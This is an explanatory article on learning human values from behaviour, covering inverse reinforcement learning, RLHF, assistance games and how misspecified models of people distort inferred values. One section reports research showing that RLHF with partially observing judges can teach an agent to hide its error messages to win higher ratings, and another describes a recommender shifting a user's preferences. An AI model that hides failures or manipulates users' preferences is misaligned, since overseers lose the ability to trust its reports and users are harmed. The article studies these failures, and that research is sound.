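# Learning human values from a model that may be wrong: detection, correction and override

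## How a system infers what people value

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which a machine infers its objective from what people do, which options they choose and what they say they want. Writing the objective by hand is harder than it looks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is then to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. Inferring the objective from people avoids that kind of mistake but allows another. Nobody can observe a person's values directly, and behaviour is evidence about them only under some assumption about how values produce behaviour. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too, and more data may only make the system more confident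 in them.

### From behaviour to values

A reward function represents what a person wants by giving numerical scores to outcomes or actions. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It predicts what a person with given values would do. A learning system uses the behavioural model in reverse, to infer which reward functions could have produced the behaviour it has recorded. The result is the system's value model, which is its current estimate of the person's reward function, with any uncertainty it retains. The system chooses its own actions using that estimate, so a mistake in the behavioural model affects those actions even when every calculation is correct.

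Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also described a problem the field still faces, which they called degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

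Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded in 2007 by keeping all the candidate reward functions and assigning each a probability. The system starts with a prior, which is the probability of each candidate before any evidence. The behavioural model supplies the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given reward function would have acted as this person did. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate given the evidence. They also proved that a system that will learn nothing further does best, in expectation, by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and planning for the average.

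The likelihood needs a formula. If the system assumed perfect choices, a single slip by the person would rule out the true reward function for good. Most work assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, under which people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have chosen. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. The inverse of β, 1/β, is the temperature. (Some papers use β for the temperature instead, so formulas that look alike can mean opposite things.) Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*,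 derive the exponential form as the distribution that makes the fewest further assumptions about someone whose choices come, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. That is a good reason to use it when little else is known about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Skalse and Abate cite work that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

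Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft treatment plans for a seriously ill patient. The assistant's hypothesis space, the set of reward functions it can consider, has two members: the patient puts length of life first, or the patient puts comfort first. At each decision the patient chooses between aggressive treatment and comfort care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than treat the disease. The preferred option has a reward of 2, the other has a reward of 0, and the temperature is 1. A patient who puts length of life first then chooses aggressive treatment with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%, while a patient who puts comfort first chooses it 12% of the time. Each choice of aggressive treatment therefore multiplies the odds of "length of life first" by the ratio of those probabilities, e², or about 7.4. Starting from even odds, the assistant assigns that hypothesis a probability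 of 88% after one such choice and 99.75% after three, when the odds are e⁶, or about 403 to 1.

The approach has a respectable record on real behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected twelve weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They applied the exponential rule to whole routes to infer how the drivers collectively weighed turns, slow roads and travel time. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picked the fastest route. Applying the exponential rule separately at each junction gave 77.3%.

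The gap between the last figure and the best one is small, but its cause matters. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, the rule gives each route a probability of one third when applied to whole routes. When applied at each junction, it gives the route with a different first turn one half and the other two one quarter each. The same trips would therefore support different conclusions about what drivers like, depending on how the modeller applied the rule. A good score on routes also doesn't establish that the inferred costs are the drivers' own, because Ziebart and colleagues had no separate record of the drivers' values to check them against.

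### One formula, many kinds of evidence

Watching someone act is only one way to learn what they value. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann formula covers most of the others, provided the modeller specifies the options the person was choosing among and a way to translate each option into a course of action that a reward function can score. They call this reward-rational choice.

| What the person does | Options the model assumes | What the system infers |
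|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstrated way probably scores higher than the rest |
| Picks one of two results | The two on show | The chosen result probably scores higher |
| States a preference or gives an instruction | Everything the person might have said | Actions that fit the statement probably score higher than actions that fit other statements |
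| Pushes a robot's arm aside | Every push the person could have made | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position, probably beats the alternatives |
| Presses the off switch | Pressing it, or doing nothing | Stopping now probably scores higher than carrying on |

The translation step is needed because an instruction has no reward of its own, and neither does the press of a button. A robot that stands still forever obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water" to the letter, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula accounts for this by dividing by everything else the person might have said. Similarly, pressing the off switch stops the machine, but it is also evidence that the machine's plan was worse than stopping. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on this interpretation to develop a theory of when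 a machine should let people press the switch.

A system can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, provided each piece is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed. In the patient's case, one later choice of comfort care would divide the odds by 7.4 and cancel one earlier choice of aggressive treatment. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the system had little information, and comparisons became more informative later, for fine adjustment.

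The weak point in inferring values from choices is knowing which options the person considered. In a comparison, the system presents the options. In a demonstration, it has to guess them, and a bad guess changes what it concludes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging only because they didn't notice the cheap packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging.

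### Comparisons and language models

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. With only two options, A and B, and β set to 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It has two equivalent forms, which *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning world models from human preferences, sets side by side:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

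Only the difference in reward matters, so a gap of 2 gives 88%, as it did for the patient. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method of that name (RLHF) in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' requests, collect people's preferences between outputs and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over a fixed set of pairs, where σ is the S-shaped function on the right of the formula above, and the preference labels usually come from human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. Lambert notes that RLHF addresses fundamentally the same problem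 as IRL, though the practice differs so much that people often treat them as separate fields. One difference that matters a good deal for error is that RLHF training settles on the single set of network weights that best fits the comparisons, so it usually produces one scoring rather than a probability distribution over many. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the part where developers use people's preferences to stand in for an objective that nobody can write down.

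### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the machine learns by observing a person's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead proposed cooperative IRL, which later work calls an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the reward function at the start, while the robot has a prior over the possibilities. Because both gain when the robot learns, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without anyone programming these in.

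An office-supplies example shows why people may act differently when a robot is learning from them. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot sees the result, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that starts with no view of which item they prefer, and assumes people act as if alone, would infer a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their two items are worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Designers should therefore expect users to depart from the most efficient way of doing a task when another way teaches the robot better.

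A robot can be impossible to steer if it ignores that people choose moves partly for what the moves convey. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, and only the person knows which. Placing the next block at the side is the only good move for the wanted shape, and one of two equally good moves for the other. If the robot assumes the person acts as if alone, a side placement can at most double the odds it assigns to the wanted shape. When the prior for that shape is below a third, the posterior therefore stays below a half, and the robot completes the wrong shape whatever the person does. Under the paper's proposed method, the robot accounts for what the person means a move to convey, and a single move is enough to identify the wanted shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can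 compute that solution exactly only for a special class of games. In general, finding the best strategies during the interaction remains intractable.

### Confident and wrong

The patient has now chosen aggressive treatment three times, and the assistant puts 99.75% on "length of life first". Suppose, though, that the patient puts comfort first but wrongly believes that comfort care means no pain relief. Aggressive treatment then looks like the option worth 2, so the patient picks it 88% of the time and has a 68% chance of picking it three times in a row. The assistant's behavioural model puts that chance at 0.17% for a comfort-first patient. Ten such choices would raise the assistant's odds on "length of life first" to about 485 million to 1. Someone who knew about the false belief would still be at even odds after ten choices, because a patient who puts length of life first would be equally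 likely to make them.

The 0.25% that the assistant still assigns to "comfort first" is uncertainty inside the model, the probability that this hypothesis is true if the behavioural model is right. The behavioural model itself can also be wrong. Skalse and Abate write f for the behavioural model that the algorithm uses and g for the one that generated the behaviour, and call f misspecified whenever f ≠ g. The posterior does not measure the gap between f and g, so the assistant would calculate the same 99.75% from the same data however large the gap was. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

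A designer who suspects a particular error can add it to the model as a hypothesis. If the designer gives 10% of the prior to "comfort first, but mistaken about comfort care" and splits the rest evenly between the original hypotheses, three choices of aggressive treatment leave "length of life first" at about 82%. Further choices will not raise it, since a mistaken patient and a life-first patient choose alike. This is a far better answer than 99.75%, but the designer could reach it only by thinking of this mistake in advance.

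How much an error of this kind matters depends on what the system does with it. An error is high-impact when it causes a large loss, nobody can undo that loss, and there is little time to step in. Each of these is a matter of degree. If the assistant only picks leaflets for the next appointment, the patient loses a few minutes. If it drafts a plan for the patient and a doctor to discuss in two weeks, an error could cause a large loss, but the doctor has time to ask what the patient thinks comfort care involves. If it books an operation for tomorrow morning that will use up most of the patient's remaining good weeks, the loss can't be undone, and there is only one night to find the mistake.

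## Where models of people go wrong

The patient avoided comfort care because they falsely believed it ruled out pain relief, and the assistant's behavioural model left out that belief. Such a model also makes assumptions about which options the person considered, what they might care about, how much of a result they saw, whether they will want the same thing next month, and whether the data came from one person or many. Any of these assumptions can be wrong on its own, and different errors lead the assistant to infer different false values.

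### False beliefs, biases and limited skill

The Boltzmann formula assumes that people's mistakes are random. When people make the same mistake repeatedly for a reason, a system using the formula can interpret it only as a preference.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who wants a coffee. She prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to a fast-food place. A system that assumes Alice knows the true layout concludes that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues simulated the situation in small mazes, with shortcuts in place of unlocked buildings. In the hardest case, the simulated person reached their preferred goal in only one maze of three, because the other two required a shortcut they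 hadn't noticed. Standard IRL inferred preference from the number of visits and confidently picked the wrong goal. A version that inferred the person's map together with their reward function picked the right one. When 100 participants watched the same routes, their judgements were much closer to those of the second version.

A maze in which the preferred goal was within easy reach helped the second version, and real data may not include such a case. If Alice only buys coffee near that courtyard, her choices fit both explanations.

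Limited skill and bias can also mislead a system about what people value. If a novice chess player keeps losing their queen by mistake, a system that assumes competent play has to find a reward function under which those moves were good. Until the last day, someone who puts off an important form looks like they don't care about it. A modeller can lower β so that the formula gives mistakes a higher probability, but this makes the system less certain about everything the person does, without specifying which mistakes are likely.

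### Options the person never considered

The shopper who missed the cheap peanuts was choosing from a shorter list than the robot assumed. Freedman and colleagues tested this error, which they call choice set misspecification, in grid worlds where some squares contain lava and a simulated person demonstrates a route. In one world, the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, and assumes that the person also considered a route that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere. When the person demonstrates a long route through some lava, the robot infers that they rejected the safe route, and its estimate of what they want becomes badly wrong.

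A robot can even infer the reverse of what a person values. Suppose the person can think of only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If every other route on the robot's list is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that the person likes long routes and likes lava. Freedman and colleagues measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. In randomly generated cases where the best route was on the robot's list but not the person's, mean regret was 2.06 if each list contained routes missing from the other, and the worst case reached 24.7. If the robot's list included everything the person had considered, mean regret was 0.23. Most wrong lists did no harm, since median regret was zero for every type of error they tried, but a few caused large losses.

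They suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options rather than too few. That probably avoids the worst reversals, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example with the goal, the robot's list contained every route the person had considered, and the extra route caused the error.

### A concern missing from the hypothesis space

A system can't infer a concern that none of its candidate reward functions includes. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, imagines a model that infers shoppers' tastes from the drinks they buy, without any record of the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days, and the model has to explain this pattern without knowing the temperature. It may attribute the pattern to a recorded variable that correlates with temperature. It may also become less certain about people's tastes, or move the estimated values of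 the drinks closer together so that chance explains more of the choices.

Collecting more sales records doesn't solve this. Steinhardt compares it to fitting a straight line to a curve, where plenty of data will determine the slope precisely, but the slope depends on which part of the curve the data came from. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive a similar result for systems that learn from comparisons while estimating a situation they can't fully see. One part of their bound on the error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the part that depends on how accurate the system's model of the situation is does not.

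Neither of the care-planning assistant's two hypotheses fits a patient who wants to live until a daughter's wedding in June and wants only comfort after that. If this patient chooses aggressive treatment four times before the wedding, the odds on "length of life first" reach e⁸, or about 2,981 to 1. That hypothesis predicted all four choices correctly, though it never quite described what the patient wanted. After the wedding it predicts the patient's choices badly, and the patient has to choose comfort care four times to bring the assistant back to even odds.

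### Judges who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, people judge results and are usually modeled as having seen everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when they haven't. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and a person judges the work from a log, but the agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages.

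Suppose the person values no attempt at 0, a failed attempt with a visible error at −5, and a failed attempt with the error hidden at −10. A blank log could mean no attempt or a hidden failure. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value the blank log at −1 and prefer it to the visible error. Training on such comparisons teaches the agent to hide its errors, even though the person dislikes hidden errors most. The person would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

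Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this kind of training goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent increases how much people overestimate its results, and gets higher ratings. In overjustification, it gives up real value to stop people from underestimating it, for example by producing long logs that the person would rather not read. They prove that if the policy with the highest ratings is not the best by the person's true values, it must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person rating them.

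Modelling the judge correctly helps, but it is not always enough. Lang and colleagues tried four settings with a simulated judge whose beliefs were given to the system exactly. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of them. A version that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Some preferences cannot be learned even with a correct model of the judge. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the person values the difference.

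### People who are still learning, or who change

Someone new to a film service may watch a bit of everything before finding out that they like thrillers. A system that assumes they already know their taste could mistake this sampling for a love of variety. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can recover from a person who is still learning, and shows that this depends on how the person learns.

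If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from imperfect choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn to match their best choice but can't count on learning more. For example, a person who always picks the first option may value only that option, or may value all of them equally. The observer can do better if the person keeps making Boltzmann-style choices while their estimates approach the true values. The person will then still sometimes pick less attractive options, at rates that depend on how much they value each one, so the observer can recover the whole reward function with an error that shrinks over time. This matters when the person's favourite option is unavailable and the observer has to choose a substitute.

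In that work, the person's true reward function stays fixed while they discover it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when it changes. For example, a user asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order a burger. The value model needs a rule for which request to follow, and no amount of data about the user's choices can provide one.

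The problem becomes harder when the system can cause the change. In another of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Bob's initial preferences rate the first exposure at −100, but that exposure changes him so that he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at the time, will therefore show him the theories whenever it plans three or more steps ahead. By the end, the system accurately estimates what Bob wants, but it also created that preference.

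Going by Bob's initial preferences doesn't reliably fix this. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him believing them, even if he later had doubts. Judging by his final preferences is worse, since it ignores what he thought beforehand. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles standard RLHF, where people rate a response after reading it, so a response that wins them over by flattery can score as well as one that helps. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and each either rewards some influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be useful. The strictest permits a policy only if every version of the person would be at least as happy with it as with the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies.

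### Several people treated as one

Developers usually train one reward model on the judgements of many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard training then ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit that people might expect.

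One example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that when the chatbot mentions the grant, 80 users in 100 each lose 1 unit of value and the other 20 each gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units per user. But the response that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it 1.39 below the response that omits it, and training teaches the chatbot to stop mentioning the grant.

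Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. They acknowledge that the average isn't always the better target, since a few people with extreme preferences can determine it. Still, a developer who uses comparisons has chosen a voting rule, perhaps unknowingly, and annotators who are aware of the rule have an incentive to exaggerate.

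The same thing happens when people answer different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, and one trained only on the helpfulness labels did so 52.4% of the time. A model trained on both kinds of label, with no way to tell them apart, did so 25.1% of the time. They also trained models that predict a range of scores for each response. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the rate for one such model from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts.

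Pooling has also been applied to higher-stakes decisions. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) criticises an earlier method that fitted a single set of scores to all survey respondents' views on who should receive a kidney, although the respondents differed greatly.

### When behaviour and stated preferences conflict

Asking people what they want is an alternative to inferring it from behaviour, which can mislead. But what people say often conflicts with what they do, and neither is reliable enough to settle every case.

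Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that someone will take it away. Their model of an online platform divides the user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise the deliberate self decides. With probability q after each item, the deliberate self is still interested, and once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also uses up time that would be worth 1 elsewhere. If an item is worth v on average while interest lasts, and the user leaves at the first chance after it ends, then

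average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of items the user consumes after they would rather have left. It makes sessions longer and the user worse off. With v = 1.5, the model gives these results:

| Change to the platform | p | q | Average session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 90% | 10 items | 5 |
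| More tempting items | 80% | 90% | 14 items | 1 |
| Even more tempting items | 90% | 90% | 19 items | −4 |
| Items that hold real interest for longer | 0 | 93% | 14 items | 7 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the second row from the fourth. The third row wouldn't last, because a user who can foresee a net loss stays away. Sessions therefore get longer as p rises, until p reaches about 83% and the user quits. This happens even though the platform is trying to make its users happy, since the model leaves out advertising and profit. The analysis depends on a value judgement that behaviour can't confirm, because Kleinberg and colleagues count the deliberate self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

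Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for the gap on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

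Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they liked it less, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent there, so on politics it favored what people did over what they said they wanted. The average gap is modest, and engagement is still some evidence of what people want. But the error was concentrated in political tweets, so an overall satisfaction score would have hidden it.

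Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This suggests that following stated preferences could narrow what people see, though re-ranking so few tweets can't show what a platform could achieve with its full supply. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covered a single period.

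What people say can also change from day to day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the dilemmas were repeated with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Across both studies, answers to the controversial dilemmas changed about 10% to 18% of the time. Few of these changes were accidental clicks, since people in the larger study could go back after each choice and did so in under 2% of cases.

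A Boltzmann model can account for some of these reversals. With β at 1, it predicts 86% consistency when the patients differ by about 1.8 units of value, and more reversals when the choice is closer. Boerstler and colleagues found more reversals on the dilemmas that were harder for people. But when they fitted models to each session separately, the models' predictions differed significantly, which suggests that people may have weighed the patients' details differently from one day to another. Most surveys of this kind include each question only once, so they would not detect such a change.

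Instructions can also fail to convey what people want. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that users often misstate an objective because they have the wrong idea of what the system will do with it. For example, a patient who tells the assistant to "do everything" may expect attentive nursing but be put on a ventilator.

### Whether there is a fixed reward function to find

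Each error so far has been a gap between the inferred reward function and a true one, which some critics doubt people have. *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, an essay on cooperative IRL, describes an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person says money, and confirms it when asked again. An AI that assumes people know their own reward function would then pursue only money. The essay proposes that people instead hold a collection of partial models, each with clear preferences in familiar situations, and that the AI and the person would have to put together an overall reward function. An AI built on that assumption would keep asking questions, such as whether the person would still want the money if there were nothing to buy and everyone despised them.

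Steinhardt similarly points out that calling a variable in a statistical model "the utility function" doesn't make it one, and that a consumer's preferences may not fit any utility function. The kidney answers are consistent with this but don't prove it, since a person with fixed values who applies them inconsistently could produce the same reversals.

The usual reply is that an approximate model can still be good enough for a limited task. The essay itself accepts that the assumption is harmless in many circumstances and becomes disastrous only when pushed to extremes. An editor's note at the top of Steinhardt's post argues that even an incomplete model of human bias will do better than assuming people choose perfectly, and that designers can improve the model as failures appear. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can define the best way to serve a person whose preferences change,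 but they point out that people still help one another in ways they find acceptable.

This reply is convincing for the care-planning assistant as long as its task is limited. A patient may have no settled view of how much pain they would accept for extra months of life, and still know, once someone has explained both options, that they don't want the operation. The assistant can help with that decision using a crude score. The same score would be a poor guide to an experimental drug that might extend the patient's life but change their personality, because none of the patient's choices so far are relevant to that trade-off.

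## How far a modelling error distorts the inferred values

Every behavioural model is approximate, so inferring values from one works well only if a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward function. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to conflict on whether this holds, mostly because the theorems use different measures of error and allow different reward functions. All of them assume some behavioural model. Without one, even perfect data about a person's behaviour would not reveal their values.

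### Behaviour alone does not determine values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a system could learn about a person if it assumed nothing about how rational they are. They divide the person into a reward function and a planner, a behavioural model that includes every bias and mistake. Here the system has to infer both. It is given the best possible data, which is what the person would do in every situation.

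Even then, any reward function could be the true one, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour the person shows.

Suppose the patient always chooses aggressive treatment over comfort care. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | Reward for aggressive treatment | Reward for comfort care | How the patient chooses | What would serve the patient |
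|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Aggressive treatment |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Comfort care |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks aggressive treatment whatever the rewards | Either |

All three predict the same choice every time, so observed choices cannot distinguish them. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity because it multiplies β by the reward, and changing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Modellers can infer the sign of the reward only because they assume that β is positive.

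Because of this ignorance, the assistant can pick the wrong treatment and lose up to 2 if rewards lie between −1 and 1. Choosing by a fair coin toss limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

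Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that explain a person's behaviour are enough to calculate that behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three explanations in the table are close to that limit. The rational one, for example, assumes that the person never makes a mistake, and a programmer can extend it to a whole life just by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

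A believable account would probably need a longer program. It might hold that the patient values time with family, dislikes pain, and misjudges both in particular ways, and each detail adds length. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. They argue that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that nobody has found a simple rule for separating wants from errors in centuries of trying. They did prove that, in any reasonable programming language, simplicity can't distinguish an account from its opposite. This is because reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it receives adds very little to the program. That result alone stops Occam's razor from selecting the right values, and adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't help.

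The system therefore needs assumptions that it can't infer from behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Assuming that β is positive excludes the anti-rational and the indifferent patient. It also makes the assistant misread a patient who is wrong about comfort care, so a designer might prefer a weaker assumption. One option is to assume that people choose well only in situations they understand. Another is to tell the system what people want in some practice tasks, so that it can learn how they plan and apply this to other tasks.

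Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice calls a bet. She may want Bob's money and think her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and infer from his confident play that his cards are stronger. The call fits both of these opposite aims. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided they interpreted the parts of that reasoning correctly. A doctor who asks what the patient thinks comfort care involves is collecting similar evidence, though interpreting the answer takes assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people can read one another because they share many such assumptions.

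### When a better model gives better values

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether a nearly correct behavioural model leads to nearly correct inferred values. They considered systems that choose the single reward function under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. A list of numbers, θ, describes the reward function, and the reward error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true θ. They measured the modelling error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's choice probabilities match the person's and grows when the person often does things to which the model assigns low probability.

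Their first result is that a very small modelling error can badly distort the inferred values. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines which end of the range is worth more. The person follows the Boltzmann formula, except that if their θ is close to 0, they greatly overrate the numbers in a tiny window at the top of the range. The window is so narrow that their overall choice probabilities barely differ from the model's. But if the only recorded choice falls inside it, the system infers that θ is close to 1, even when it is close to 0. Hong and colleagues prove that errors this serious are possible in any task with a continuous range of actions. For any set of recorded choices, and any modelling error above zero, there could be a person who fits the model that closely in every situation and whose squared reward error exceeds half of the largest possible value.

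They consider this unlikely in practice, since the person's quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to be. Their second result excludes such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter increases, an option that has started to lose its appeal can't regain it. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. More exactly, if the logarithm of an option's probability is plotted against the reward parameters, it must form a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, c. The same must hold for the designer's model. Then

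expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × weighted KL divergence

The divergence weights each situation by how often the person meets it, so errors about situations that never arise add nothing to it. When c is small, the likelihood is nearly flat across reward functions, so the data barely distinguish one from another and the guarantee is weak.

For example, let θ be the patient's reward for aggressive treatment minus their reward for comfort care. Suppose θ lies between −2 and 2, and its true value is 2. The assistant assumes that β is 1, but the patient is less consistent, with a β of 0.7, and chooses aggressive treatment 80% of the time instead of the 88% expected if β were 1. With plenty of data, the assistant infers that θ is 1.4, a squared error of 0.36. The KL divergence is about 0.025 and c is about 0.078, so the bound on the squared error is 0.65.

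Hong and colleagues also show that the modelling error grows at most in proportion to mistakes about the person's discount rate or transition model. The discount rate, γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward. The transition model gives the probability of each outcome of an action. These bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound on the KL divergence is 3.6, over a hundred times the divergence in the patient's example. The bounds reach zero when the model is exactly right, but the error doesn't necessarily fall with every improvement to the model.

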